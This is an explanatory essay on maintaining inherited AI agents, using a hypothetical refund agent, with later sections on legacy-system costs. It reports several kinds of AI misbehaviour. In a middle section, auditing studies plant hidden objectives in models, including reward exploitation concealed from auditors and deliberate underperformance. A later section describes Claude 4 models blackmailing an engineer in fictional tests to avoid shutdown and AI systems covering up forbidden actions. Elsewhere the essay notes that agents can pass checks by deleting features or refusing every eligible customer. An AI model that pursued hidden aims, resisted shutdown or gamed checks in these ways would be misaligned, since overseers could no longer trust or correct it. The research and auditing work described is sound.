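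Anthropic's experience in April 2026 is closer to the maintainer's position. After several weeks of testing had shown no harm, it added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited the length of replies. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how the company later removed lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed that the new line reduced performance by 3%, and Anthropic removed the line four days after releasing it. For an agent with a 95% success rate, detecting a three-point drop would take more than 1,000 cases per version, so a small company could easily miss one.

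Several studies have removed instructions and found little or no effect. That doesn't always mean the instructions were useless.

In some cases the model already behaves as the instruction asks, even without it. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) trained a model to use no more access than a task required, then removed the wording about access from its prompt. Over 1,648 runs per condition, the trained model completed 97.63% of tasks safely both with and without the wording. With a one-line prompt it completed 97.39% safely, while the untrained model fell from 61.65% to 57.95%. A maintainer could safely delete such wording for the trained model, but might need to restore it for the next model.

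An instruction may also change how an agent behaves without changing its score. Khatri's *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) compared ways of supplying instruction files to two coding agents in 288 runs on 17 tasks, and found no measurable effect on whether the agents solved the task. The study was too small to rule out effects below about 10 to 15 points. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) also found no significant effect on success, but it found that the agents generally followed the files, tested more and explored more widely.

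An answer can even stay the same by coincidence. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) gives the example of an arithmetic puzzle about how long some workers will take. Removing the puzzle's numbers changed the answer in only one of five runs, because the model guessed a small number of hours and the original answer was also small. Removing an instruction to report a smaller value than calculated did not change the answer in any of five runs, but that result is compatible with a true rate of change as high as 45%.

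If a maintainer removes text from a prompt until the tests fail, what remains depends on the choice of tests. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* applied delta debugging to a 1,749-character worked example in a prompt and removed an average of 65.3% of it across six models and two temperature settings, with a range of 38.4% to 87.3%. The shortened example only had to give the right results on two test inputs, so the algorithm could delete anything those inputs did not need. If the refund agent's maintainer did this with test cases that included no Friday orders, the Friday line would be among the first to be removed.

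### Instructions that affect each other

Removing one instruction at a time can miss a safeguard that two instructions both provide. Suppose another line in the refund prompt sends every order with a promotion code to a human. If a maintainer removes only the Friday line, final-sale orders that used a code still go to a human, and if they remove only the promotion line, the Friday line still blocks those refunds. The agent refunds these orders only when both lines are missing, so a maintainer who tests each removal separately could delete both without realising that this allows the refunds.

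Instructions can also interfere with each other. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) tested all 231 pairs from a set of instructions about the form of an answer. If a model follows each of two instructions 90% of the time and they don't affect each other, it should follow both 81% of the time. Fifteen pairs were logically impossible to follow together. Of the other 216, about 12% did significantly worse than their separate rates predicted. For example, the model never gave exactly five bullet points and a section on assumptions when asked for both. The 12% figure is uncertain because the confidence interval reported with it, 4.6% to 11.6%, ends below it. The pattern of conflicts was only weakly similar across three models (correlations of 0.23 to 0.28), so a maintainer should repeat pair tests after changing models.

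*Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) scores conflict more simply, by counting the responses that break at least one of the two instructions. That count can be high just because one instruction is hard, so comparing the result with the separate rates is a better way to find true interactions.

*Imperative Interference* (Mason, 2026) reports the most detailed ablation of a production prompt. *Arbiter* (2026) had earlier split Claude Code's system prompt into 56 blocks and found 21 places where they appeared to interfere. Mason could remove 22 of the blocks without breaking the agent's tools or security rules, and wrote a test for each. With the English prompt, removing any one of these blocks lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's average compliance across the tests. The largest drop was 0.140 on a scale from 0 to 1. Failing a block's own test could lower the average by at most 1/22, or about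 0.045, so removing that block must have weakened compliance with other instructions too. With a Spanish translation of the prompt, removing a single block improved compliance in most cases.

This is good evidence that instructions interact, but the sizes of the effects are less certain. Mason ran each test only three times, and the model being tested judged its own answers on at least seven of the 22 tests. The experiments cost $69 in total, so a small company could afford to try something similar.

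A maintainer can test several pairs of blocks with one prompt. Mason used covering arrays, which are sets of prompts that each leave out several blocks, chosen so that every pair is left out together at least once. Eight prompts are enough in principle for 22 blocks. If a prompt performs badly, the maintainer still has to find which of the missing blocks caused it. *Arbiter* narrows the search by checking only blocks that are likely to affect each other, such as two that cover the same topic.

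The simplest way to test one suspicious pair of instructions is to run the agent with both, with each one alone, and with neither. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) used this design to study why models ignored emotional appeals in applicants' statements. Removing the rules against considering such appeals shifted outcomes by 0.9%, and mixing the statement in with the facts shifted them by 2.3%, so neither feature accounted for the models' resistance.

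### What logs and traces add

A trace of the agent's steps can show a change that doesn't appear in the final answer. Bhardwaj condensed each trace into a short list of numbers describing features such as which tools the agent used. Comparing these lists detected changes 86% of the time in a setting where pass-or-fail results detected none. A difference in the traces shows only that the agent behaved differently, not that it got worse.

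Traces also allow a form of specification mining. Agent Behavior Mining, described by Ge and colleagues, records model calls, tool calls and costs in a standard format. Existing software can then reconstruct the usual sequence of steps and find departures from it. Eighteen practitioners tried it in a workshop with invented faults, but nobody has yet shown that it reduces incidents in real use. If the refund agent always checks the delivery date before paying, the check might be a requirement or just a tendency of the model.

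Simple searches of traces can miss cases that are worded unexpectedly. Ge and colleagues describe a detector for cases where a tool fails silently and the agent then cites a policy as the reason for refusing. It raised no false alarms in the runs they report, but it missed the only real case because the agent had said it was unable to help instead of citing a policy. If the refund agent's order lookup fails and the agent tells the customer that Friday orders are not refundable, a maintainer who mines the logs will infer a refund rule that does not exist.

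The maintainer can test what the Friday line does by replaying the same cases with and without it. Comparing logs from before and after 9 September 2025, when the line first appeared, would not separate its effect from those of the shop's promotions and customers, which also changed that autumn. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes a similar problem with an agent that helped people reflect on their careers. The same model worked under a strict prompt in one study and a looser one in the next, but the participants had changed too, so the researchers treated the differences in the agent's behaviour as descriptive only.

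Research offers less help with what comes after the diagnosis. Ge and colleagues counted 264 contributions on testing agents and 54 on maintaining them.

### Testing the Friday line

The commit, the ticket and the author's memory left two explanations for the line: it enforced final-sale terms, or it stopped the old model from approving late returns. The maintainer removes the line and gives the old model 50 test cases of each kind. These are the invented results:

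| Case | Should the agent refund it? | Friday orders refunded | Tuesday orders refunded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary order, within 30 days | Yes | 49 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Ordinary order, one day late | No | 31 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| Final-sale order, within 30 days | No, if the shop still has final sales | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |

The old model does miscount. The return period for a Friday order ends on a Sunday, and the model often approves a request that arrives the next day, Monday. It also refunds final-sale orders on any day, because nothing else in the prompt forbids it. The line therefore prevents two kinds of wrong refund, and the tests can't show which one the author meant to prevent.

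The test cases show what would go wrong without the line for late returns, which is more useful to the maintainer than knowing the author's motive. Running the same cases on the new model will show whether the shop still needs the line.

With the line in place, the agent also refuses nearly every customer who ordered on a Friday and is entitled to a refund. A characterisation test would record those refusals as the expected result, and a new model that refunded these customers would fail it. A larger sample wouldn't help, because it would only contain more refusals. The tests can measure precisely what the agent does, but whether that behaviour is a fault or a requirement depends on what the shop wants.

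Someone with authority over refunds therefore has to go through the differences and decide what the agent should do in each case. The maintainer can make this easier by asking about specific customers instead of the prompt, for example whether the shop should refund someone who bought an ordinary kettle on a Friday and returned it after ten days. The maintainer should record the answer in the evaluation suite, along with who gave it and why.

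That person may also know about a risk the tests missed. Since November, Friday payments have cleared late, so the line now also stops the agent from refunding money the shop has not yet received. If every payment in the test copy has already cleared, running more tests on it won't reveal this risk.

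## Whether purpose can be recovered from learned behaviour

The tests on the refund agent also found a habit that its prompt doesn't explain. When a customer ordered on a Friday and asks for a refund one day late, the old model often approves it. The provider presumably didn't intend the model to miscount days across a weekend. The maintainer can look for the cause of this habit, but the habit probably has no purpose to recover.

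### Three sources of behaviour

Some of what an agent does is requested behaviour, which its builders asked for in the prompt. The refund agent turns away Friday orders because of a line in its prompt, and whoever added that line wanted it there, at least at the time.

Trained-in behaviour is what the provider deliberately trained the model to do. If the agent won't tell one customer where another lives, although the prompt never mentions addresses, the provider probably trained the model to protect private information. Someone intended this behaviour, but they work for another company.

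Training also produces accidental behaviour, such as the miscounted weekends. This behaviour has a cause, perhaps a shortage of training examples about deadlines, but it has no purpose, just as a typing error has none.

Prompt ablation, which means removing parts of the prompt to see what changes, can usually separate behaviour the prompt requested from the rest. It is much harder to tell behaviour the provider trained in deliberately from behaviour that training produced by accident, because both come from the same weights and look the same to a customer. If an agent apologises twice in every refusal, the provider may have wanted an apologetic model, or the people who rated its answers during training may have given apologetic ones slightly higher marks.

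### The goblin line

In April 2026, people noticed an odd instruction in the prompt of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI* quotes it: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons", or other creatures, unless they are clearly relevant. The line was in a file OpenAI had made public. Gizmodo's *'Never Talk About Goblins'* guessed correctly that it was there to correct a habit of the model's, but nobody could have worked out the cause of the habit from the file.

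OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and that staff saw an even bigger increase with GPT-5.4. They found that the mentions clustered among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Nerdy responses therefore averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

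The Nerdy prompt's request for playful language explained only part of this. Staff then compared answers the model had given to the same problems during training. In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin". As the habit grew under the Nerdy prompt, it also grew without the prompt, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI thinks that later training on the model's own answers helped to spread the habit.

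OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so the company added the instruction to Codex's prompt.

This case involves all three sources of behaviour. OpenAI deliberately trained the model to have a playful style, the goblins were an accident, and the prompt contains an instruction to leave them out. The reason for that instruction lay in the model's training, so a maintainer who searched the prompt's history would at best have found a note about too many goblins.

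OpenAI's evidence for the cause is indirect, because the company doesn't report training a second model without the reward to see whether the goblins disappeared. Still, the explanation fits the data well. Outsiders could not have produced it, since they can't see the rewards or the training data. They can only measure what the goblin instructions do, which anyone can test with a command OpenAI published that starts Codex without them.

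### Accidents in ordinary code

Ordinary programs also do things that nobody intended. Suppose a function returns a shop's customers in alphabetical order only because of how it happens to store them, and another team's invoicing program relies on that order. Programmers call this Hyrum's law, after the software engineer Hyrum Wright. If a system has enough users, each thing it observably does will have somebody depending on it.

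This is only a partial parallel to accidental behaviour in a model. The alphabetical order is a side effect of code written for another purpose, so a programmer can find that code and see why it produces the order. Nobody wrote the part of the model that miscounts weekends, and it may not be a separate part. An accident in code also tends to stay in one place, whereas the goblins spread from one personality to the others.

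But in both cases, accidental behaviour can acquire a purpose later. The alphabetical order has a purpose once the invoicing team relies on it. If the refund agent's customers like the double apology, the shop may decide to keep it. The maintainer should then record that the shop made this decision, not the model's builders.

### Reverse engineering and interpretability

Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings, and people often compare it to reverse engineering compiled programs. A compiler turns source code into machine code, the basic instructions that a processor carries out. A decompiler groups those instructions into functions and loops, then writes approximate source code, usually without the original names and comments. Someone still has to work out that a particular function reserves airline seats, which is the concept assignment problem again.

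| | Reverse engineering a compiled program | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Starts from | Machine code, whose instructions the processor's maker documents | Weights, and activations (the numbers a model computes while it processes a text) |
| Produces | Approximate source code for the whole program | Descriptions of parts of the model's processing, such as which concepts are active at a given word |
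| How people check it | Compile the recovered code and compare its outputs with the original's | Alter the part in question and see whether behaviour changes as predicted, or try the method on models with a known answer |

Compiled programs and models are both fully known at the lowest level. Anyone with a model's weights can calculate every number it produces. But a compiled program came from text that people wrote, so a decompiler has something definite to approximate. A model has no such text to recover, because training adjusted its weights until its outputs scored well. Nothing guarantees that steps such as "count the days" and "compare with the limit" exist inside it as separate parts.

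*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents an interpretability method that trains two copies of a model together. One copy is trained to turn an activation into a written description, and the other to rebuild the activation from that description alone. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description must have carried much of the original's information.

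A good reconstruction doesn't prove that the description is true, because the training rewards only the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods, such as varying the prompt. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its answer never mentioned a test.

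Two leading groups no longer put complete reverse engineering first. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, report that their team at Google DeepMind gave up that goal in favour of methods that solve particular problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team made a similar shift, partly because the company increasingly needs to find the causes of unwanted behaviour. An agent's maintainer shouldn't expect the equivalent of decompiled source code soon.

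### Looking for a planted aim

The most direct way to test whether auditors can recover a trained-in aim is to plant one and see whether they find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that they trained a model to pursue high scores by exploiting flaws in how its answers were marked, then trained it to conceal this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its aim, and three found it. In a later exercise, access to models' inputs and outputs alone was not enough for auditors to spot the models that deliberately did badly on tests.

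Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, so Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced them with an AI agent in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. The agent had chat access, data analysis tools and interpretability tools. It tended to fixate on its early guesses, and solved the same game in 13% of attempts. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42%. At the 13% rate, at least one of four independent attempts would succeed about 43% of the time (1 − 0.87⁴), but somebody would still have to recognise the right answer.

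Sheshadri and colleagues ran a much larger test, on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. They trained each version to show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, they trained one version for every combination of two sources, example conversations or documents describing the behaviour, and two methods of teaching the model not to confess. An investigating agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each version 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the behaviour in each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

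| What the agent had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that writes varied openings for the audited model to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a helper that gets the audited model to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a helper that writes the first words of the audited model's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus summaries from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
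| Chat, plus an adjustment to the model's activations meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The best tools worked on the model's inputs and outputs rather than its internals. One of them had the audited model write the user's side of a conversation. Researchers had planted a tendency to give only positive feedback to people doing research at Anthropic, and the model produced users who said they worked at the company. The auditing agent followed up this clue and found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how it had been planted. Ordinary chat rarely revealed it.

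Interpretability tools helped in some cases. Ordinary chat revealed one model's scepticism of AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs, and a tool that breaks activations into recognisable topics raised that to 8. But a tool that supplied the first words of replies reached 15 without examining the model's internals.

The success rate also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged over all the tools, it was 51.3% for models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, and 22.2% for models trained on conversations and given the stronger training. Nobody knows which of these is closer to a commercial model. A more capable investigator than Haiku 4.5, a small model, would probably succeed more often.

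These success rates measure how often an auditor finds an aim that exists. A maintainer also needs to know how often an auditor reports an aim that doesn't exist, and the results can't show this because all 56 models had something planted in them. False reports are a real risk, since the adjustment for honesty often led models to admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

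Even a correct answer identifies only a model's aim, not why its builders gave it that aim. An auditor who reports that a model favours Russia's interests has found what Sheshadri and colleagues trained it to do. But the auditor could not learn from the weights that the researchers built it to test auditors.

### Comparing a model before and after training

If an auditor has the model from before the training as well, they can look for what changed. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this with 33 models that researchers had fine-tuned, meaning trained further, for a narrow purpose:

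1. Run the original and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text that have nothing to do with the purpose.
2. Record both models' activations for the first five tokens, subtract one set from the other, and average the differences.
3. Translate the average difference into related words. For a model trained on false facts about baking, these included "culinary".
4. Add the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers everyday questions, and see what its answers turn into.
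5. Give the results to an AI agent, which can put five questions to both models before it says what the training was for.

When given the activation differences, the agent identified at least the broad aim for 91% of the models, compared with 39% when it had only chat and 50 questions. It got most of the details right for 30% of the models with the activation differences and 1% without them.

In one case, researchers gave a model a preference for cats by training it only on lists of numbers. An agent examining the model identified the preference without asking it any questions. A maintainer who had kept the training data would have seen only numbers, so training data doesn't always show what a model learned from it.

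This success may not carry over to the models that companies rent. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace after the kind of broad training that turns a model into a general assistant. When they mixed an equal amount of ordinary text into the narrow training data, no agent averaged above 2 out of 5. The method better suits a company that has fine-tuned an open-weight model on, say, its own refund conversations. The company would have to keep a copy of the original model. If that copy is lost, an earlier version from the same family may work, since the agent did about as well with one in a smaller test.

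*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) extends the comparison to individual neurons, the smallest units of a model, and finds that this helps an auditor discover hidden behaviours. It also examines methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge, most of which seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A behaviour can therefore disappear from every test and still be in the model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes the differences between models in words, using only prompts that never mention the planted secret so that a correct answer can't come from a hint in the prompt.

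*Diff Mining* (2026) needs less access. It compares the scores the two models give to every possible next token and picks out the tokens the fine-tuned model favours more. This identified more than a third of a set of planted biases without any questions aimed at them. It also detected the subject of the training better than earlier methods, many of which need access to a model's internals. But an auditor still needs both models and their scores, and a company that rents a model through a chat service may get neither.

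### Inferring principles from choices

Providers often train models on preferences. A person or another model sees two answers and picks the better one, and training makes answers like the chosen one more likely. If the guidelines behind these choices are lost but a record of the choices survives, maintainers may be able to work out the guidelines from that record.

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, set this up as a search for a short list of principles. The best list is the one that lets a language model, reading only the principles, reproduce as many of the original choices as possible. Their method has five steps:

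1. Show a model each pair of answers with the choice, and ask for principles that would explain it.
2. Group the principles that mean nearly the same thing.
3. Keep one principle from each group.
4. Test how often each principle leads a model to the original choice.
5. Discard the principles that don't help or seldom apply, and keep the best of the rest.

In the hardest test, Findeis and colleagues reversed human preferences so that a model had to choose answers it would normally reject. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of these reversed choices without principles, and with 66% of the choices in a separate set when given principles inferred from 65 pairs. The principles clearly captured some of what drove the choices, but far from all of it, since random guessing would score 50%.

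Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that the list loses information and that different lists can fit the same choices, which seriously limits its use for recovering intent. Suppose the shop's staff had chosen between draft replies, and every refusal they preferred concerned a Friday order that was both final sale and returned late. "Refuse final-sale orders" and "refuse late returns" would then reproduce their choices equally well. More data would help only if it included final-sale orders returned on time, or late returns of orders that were not final sale.

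The method can also drop a correct rule that rarely applies. By default, it discards any principle that applies to fewer than 10% of the pairs. If final-sale orders made up 3% of the shop's cases, it would discard the rule about them, however reliably staff had followed it. A maintainer could lower the threshold, but would then have to sort through more principles that fit the data by chance.

Companies that rent a model can't see the preference data it was trained on, but they may have some of their own. If staff sometimes corrected the refund agent's drafts before sending them, each correction shows that they preferred the corrected answer to the draft. Principles inferred from these corrections would describe what the shop's staff want.

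### Whether stated intentions predict behaviour

If a provider publishes its intentions, a maintainer doesn't have to infer them. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) explains how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave and why, and the company uses it in training. Willison's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) reports that the document is more than 35,000 tokens long, over ten times the length of the published system prompt for Claude Opus 4.5.

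Part of this intent came to light before Anthropic published it. Willison describes how a user, Richard Weiss, got Opus 4.5 to output a long document about its values that was not in its system prompt. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the company had used the document in training. So a user can recover recorded intent by chatting with a rented model, but this worked because the provider had trained the model on a written statement. Outsiders could be sure of the document only once Askell had confirmed it, because a model can also produce a convincing text that matches no real document.

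A provider's published statement of values, such as Anthropic's constitution, helps a maintainer tell intended behaviour from accidents. If the agent's behaviour matches the constitution, the provider probably trained it in on purpose, and if the agent does the opposite, that is probably an accident. A statement this general is unlikely to help with most small habits, like double apologies. The constitution also covers only Anthropic's main, general-access models, and the company says some of its specialised models don't fully fit it.

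Whether a model does what the statement says is a separate question. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence. In fictional tests, Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, which Anthropic had not intended. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the main cause was a gap in training. Nearly all the examples meant to teach good behaviour were chats in which the model had no tools, and these had not prepared it to act as an agent. The researchers could reach this conclusion because they could change the training and measure the result.

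The researchers also trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of situations similar to the tests, each with an answer in which the model behaved well. This only reduced the rate of bad behaviour from 22% to 15%. When the answers also discussed the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%. Answers with reasons may have been better in other ways too, so the reasons may not account for the whole difference.

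Training on situations like the tests also didn't improve results on separate audits. Training on conversations in which a user faced a dilemma and the model gave thoughtful advice generalized better. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well on the original tests as 85 million tokens of test-like situations, and the resulting model did better on a broader assessment.

In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, which is still high for a model that had been taught its builders' intentions. Models that could recall more of the constitution also tended to behave better, so they weren't just memorising the text. Models also answered somewhat differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think.

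Lindsey was still cautious seven months later, when Anthropic had newer models. Efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts, and Claude and other systems had by then attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. A provider's statement is therefore a good guide to what the provider would regard as a fault, but a weaker one to what a model will do in an unfamiliar setting. The refund agent's maintainer should be especially careful with tool use, because Claude 4's good behaviour in chat didn't carry over to its use as an agent.

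### What a company that rents its model can do

A company without access to weights or training data can't compare activations, search for the examples that taught a habit, or retrain the model to test an explanation. It can still narrow down where a behaviour comes from. For the double apology, the refund agent's maintainer could take these steps:

1. Remove every line of the prompt that might encourage apologies, then try the model with no system prompt at all. If the apologies continue, the model is the likely source.
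2. Look for the behaviour in what the provider has published about that particular model.
3. Run the same cases on an older version and on another provider's model. If only one version apologises twice, something in its training is probably responsible. If they all do, the habit may come from the human writing that all such models learn from.
4. Have another model write many varied test conversations, to find out when the habit appears.
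5. Report it to the provider and ask. OpenAI began looking into GPT-5.1's verbal habits after users complained about its manner.

Free tools can help with the fourth step. Petri expands a short description into a long test conversation, and Anthropic also offers Bloom, an open-source tool for automated behaviour tests. The maintainer should write descriptions that suit the shop, because Petri's standard ones mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, which is one reason Petri did poorly in the tests by Sheshadri and colleagues.

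Most renters probably can't achieve the 58.0% success rate in those tests. Sheshadri and colleagues class the best tools as "black-box" because the tools don't look inside the model, but using them requires control over the raw text that the model continues, which a hosted chat service may not allow. The 35.5% for ordinary chat is a more realistic comparison. But the models in those tests had been trained to hide their behaviour. The refund agent's old model doesn't hide its miscounting, and 50 well-chosen test cases were enough to expose it.

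These steps can show that the old model miscounts weekends without any prompting and that the provider has never mentioned it, but only the provider could find out why the model does this.

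## Whether to keep, rebuild or retire an inherited agent

The refund agent's maintainer can decide what to do with the agent without knowing why its model miscounts weekends. The decision depends mostly on what the agent will cost to maintain and on what the shop might lose by replacing it.

### What legacy systems cost

Lientz and Swanson's *Software Maintenance Management* (1980) gives the best-known breakdown of maintenance work. Managers of 487 data-processing departments estimated how their staff divided maintenance time. About half went on improvements, mostly ones users asked for. A little under a quarter went on adapting programs to new data, hardware or system software, and a little over a fifth on fixing faults.

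These are managers' estimates, and records can differ from them. Schach and colleagues (2003) classified the recorded changes to three programs and found that a much larger share were fault fixes than the managers had estimated. Cai and colleagues found the opposite mismatch for AI coding rules, where developers remembered making many corrections but the records contained few.

The most-quoted figures on old systems come from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. According to GAO's *Which Critical Government IT Systems Are Most In Need of Modernization?* (2025), the government spends more than $100 billion a year on IT, and about 80% of that, or roughly $80 billion, goes on operating and maintaining existing systems. The 80% covers everything already in use, including nearly new systems, though people sometimes quote it as the cost of legacy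 systems. GAO's *Agencies Need to Continue Addressing Critical Legacy Systems* (2023) reports that the ten systems GAO had judged most in need of modernisation in 2019 cost about $337 million a year to run. That is roughly 0.4% of the $80 billion.

Other popular figures are harder to trace. According to the summary of PYMNTS's *2 Engineers, Unlimited Tokens and Cisco’s 98% Rewrite* (2026), banks spend "up to 85%" of their IT budgets on keeping decades-old systems running. The summary gives no source, and the claim would be true even if only one bank spent that much. People also often repeat that maintenance takes 60% to 80% of a program's lifetime cost, without citing a source or saying whether new features count as maintenance.

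There is better evidence that tangled code costs more to maintain. In *Software Complexity and Maintenance Costs* (1993), Banker, Datar and colleagues studied COBOL programs at a bank and estimated that high complexity accounted for about a quarter of maintenance costs. The evidence on documentation is mixed. In *The Impact of UML Documentation on Software Maintenance* (2006), Arisholm, Briand and colleagues compared participants who had design diagrams with others who had none. The diagrams led to more correct changes on complex tasks but didn't save time overall. Diagrams show how a program fits together, not why, so this is only indirect evidence about the value of recording reasons. It does suggest that the main benefit of recording them may be fewer mistakes, which a count of working hours would miss.

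### An estimate for the refund agent

A rough annual estimate needs only the number of times each kind of work comes up and the hours it takes:

hours per year = sum of *n* × (*u* + *e* + *t*)

Here *n* is the number of events a year, and *u*, *e* and *t* are the hours spent understanding, editing and testing for each event. All the inputs below are assumptions except the 0.8 migrations a year, which is consistent with the earlier estimate of three to six in five years.

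| Work | Times a year | Understanding, no recorded reasons | Understanding, with recorded reasons | Editing | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced migration | 0.8 | 40 hours | 10 hours | 10 hours | 30 hours |
| Requested change | 24 | 4 hours | 1.5 hours | 1 hour | 3 hours |
| Incident | 4 | 10 hours | 4 hours | 2 hours | 6 hours |

Without recorded reasons, maintenance takes 328 hours a year, made up of 64 for migrations, 192 for requested changes and 72 for incidents. With recorded reasons, it takes 220 hours. At £50 an hour, the yearly cost is £11,000 instead of £16,400.

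The saving of 108 hours depends entirely on the assumption that recorded reasons make the agent much quicker to understand, which nobody has measured for agents. But recording them could be worthwhile even if the effect is much smaller. If writing down a reason takes 15 minutes, doing so for all 29 or so events takes about seven hours a year. That saves time overall if it cuts the 168 hours spent understanding the agent by more than about 4%.

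Doubling one input at a time shows which ones matter most:

| Input doubled | Hours per year, no recorded reasons |
|---|---|
| None | 328 |
| Number of requested changes | 520 |
| Understanding time | 496 |
| Testing time | 448 |
| Number of incidents | 400 |
| Number of migrations | 392 |
| Editing time | 368 |

The number of requested changes matters most and varies most between companies. Many companies never change their instruction files. If the shop asks for only two changes a year, these take 16 hours, and migrations and incidents make up most of the remaining work. Editing matters least, although a prompt's main attraction is that anyone can edit it in minutes.

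The estimate leaves out the cost of wrong decisions, which could easily be larger than the maintenance bill. Halving the time spent on testing would save 60 hours, or £3,000. If the weaker tests let through a fault that affects one message in a thousand, an agent that handles 500 messages a day would make about 180 extra mistakes a year. At £20 each, they would cost about £3,650.

### Five options

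**Leaving the agent alone** is reasonable if it does a narrow job on a model the company controls. The refund agent's maintainer has only 90 days before the model disappears. Old government systems have no such deadline, and agencies have left many of them running. FedScoop, a news site about government technology, reported in July 2025 that agencies had modernised only three of GAO's ten systems in six years. The other seven were 23 to 59 years old. Kevin Walsh of GAO explains that such systems cost more partly because the people who knew how to maintain them have retired. Seven of the 11 systems on GAO's newer list had known security weaknesses.

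The maintainer can **wrap the agent with checks**, keeping it and putting ordinary code around it. Banks sometimes treat old systems this way. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Hands Banks a Shortcut Around Billion-Dollar Core Rewrites* (2026) describes an employee who reads a balance off a decades-old terminal and types it into a newer web form. The article presents AI as an alternative to replacing such systems or connecting them one by one.

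The refund agent's wrapper would sit between the model and the payment system. It would check that the request arrived within 30 days, that the order was not final sale, and that the customer's payment has cleared. These checks would cover every known reason for the Friday line, so the shop could then delete it. A programmer can read the checks and test them exactly, and they won't change when the model does.

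Such checks can prevent wrong refunds but not wrong refusals, and a poorly designed one can encourage refusals. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) found that cheaper coding agents could repair violations of a project's rules when an outside checker reported them. But it warns that "keeping the feature has to be one of the constraints", because an agent can also remove a violation by deleting the code that caused it. A refund agent could likewise satisfy all three checks by refusing everyone, so the maintainer should also track how many eligible customers it turns away.

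**A team can replace an inherited agent piece by piece.** *COBOL still runs critical business systems* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a market moving towards gradual modernisation, because decades of business rules and data links surround the old code. Agents can change gradually too. When Anthropic updated Claude Research, some agents were in the middle of long tasks. Ge and colleagues report that the team ran the old and new versions side by side and moved traffic across a little at a time. The shop could send 5% of its messages to a new version and compare the results, as long as the old model is still available.

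A prompt is harder to replace piece by piece than the surrounding code and checks, because removing one instruction can change how the model follows the others.

To **rebuild** the agent, the shop writes down its refund policy and builds a new agent from that. The usual danger is ending up with two systems, and Walsh says agencies need a plan for turning off the old one or they have to maintain both. Of the 11 systems on GAO's newer list, three had complete modernisation plans and two had none. MeriTalk, another site that covers government technology, quotes GAO's warning that missing plans make overruns and failure more likely. That warning is an auditor's judgement, and GAO has not compared projects with and without plans in these reports.

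**Switching the agent off** is probably the right choice for many of the idle agents that Arrakis found. The owner should first check whether the agent has any yearly tasks, then remove both the agent and its access rights. The refund agent answers 500 messages a day, so switching it off would mean hiring people to answer them. Knowing what that would cost is still useful, because if the agent's mistakes and maintenance cost more, the shop should not keep it.

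### Rebuild or repair

The best case for rebuilding is Naur's argument that if nobody can recover the builders' understanding from what they left behind, a new team should start afresh and develop its own. This takes less work for a prompt than for the programs he had in mind, because a person can write 900 words in a day. Rebuilding also forces the organization to decide what it wants the agent to do, a question that a maintainer can avoid by patching the old prompt.

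Suppose a rebuild takes 200 hours and produces an agent with recorded reasons for everything. By the estimate above, it would save 108 hours a year and make up for the time spent in just under two years. But the maintainer could get much of the same saving by writing down reasons for the existing lines as they come up, so the saving is not really a reason to rebuild.

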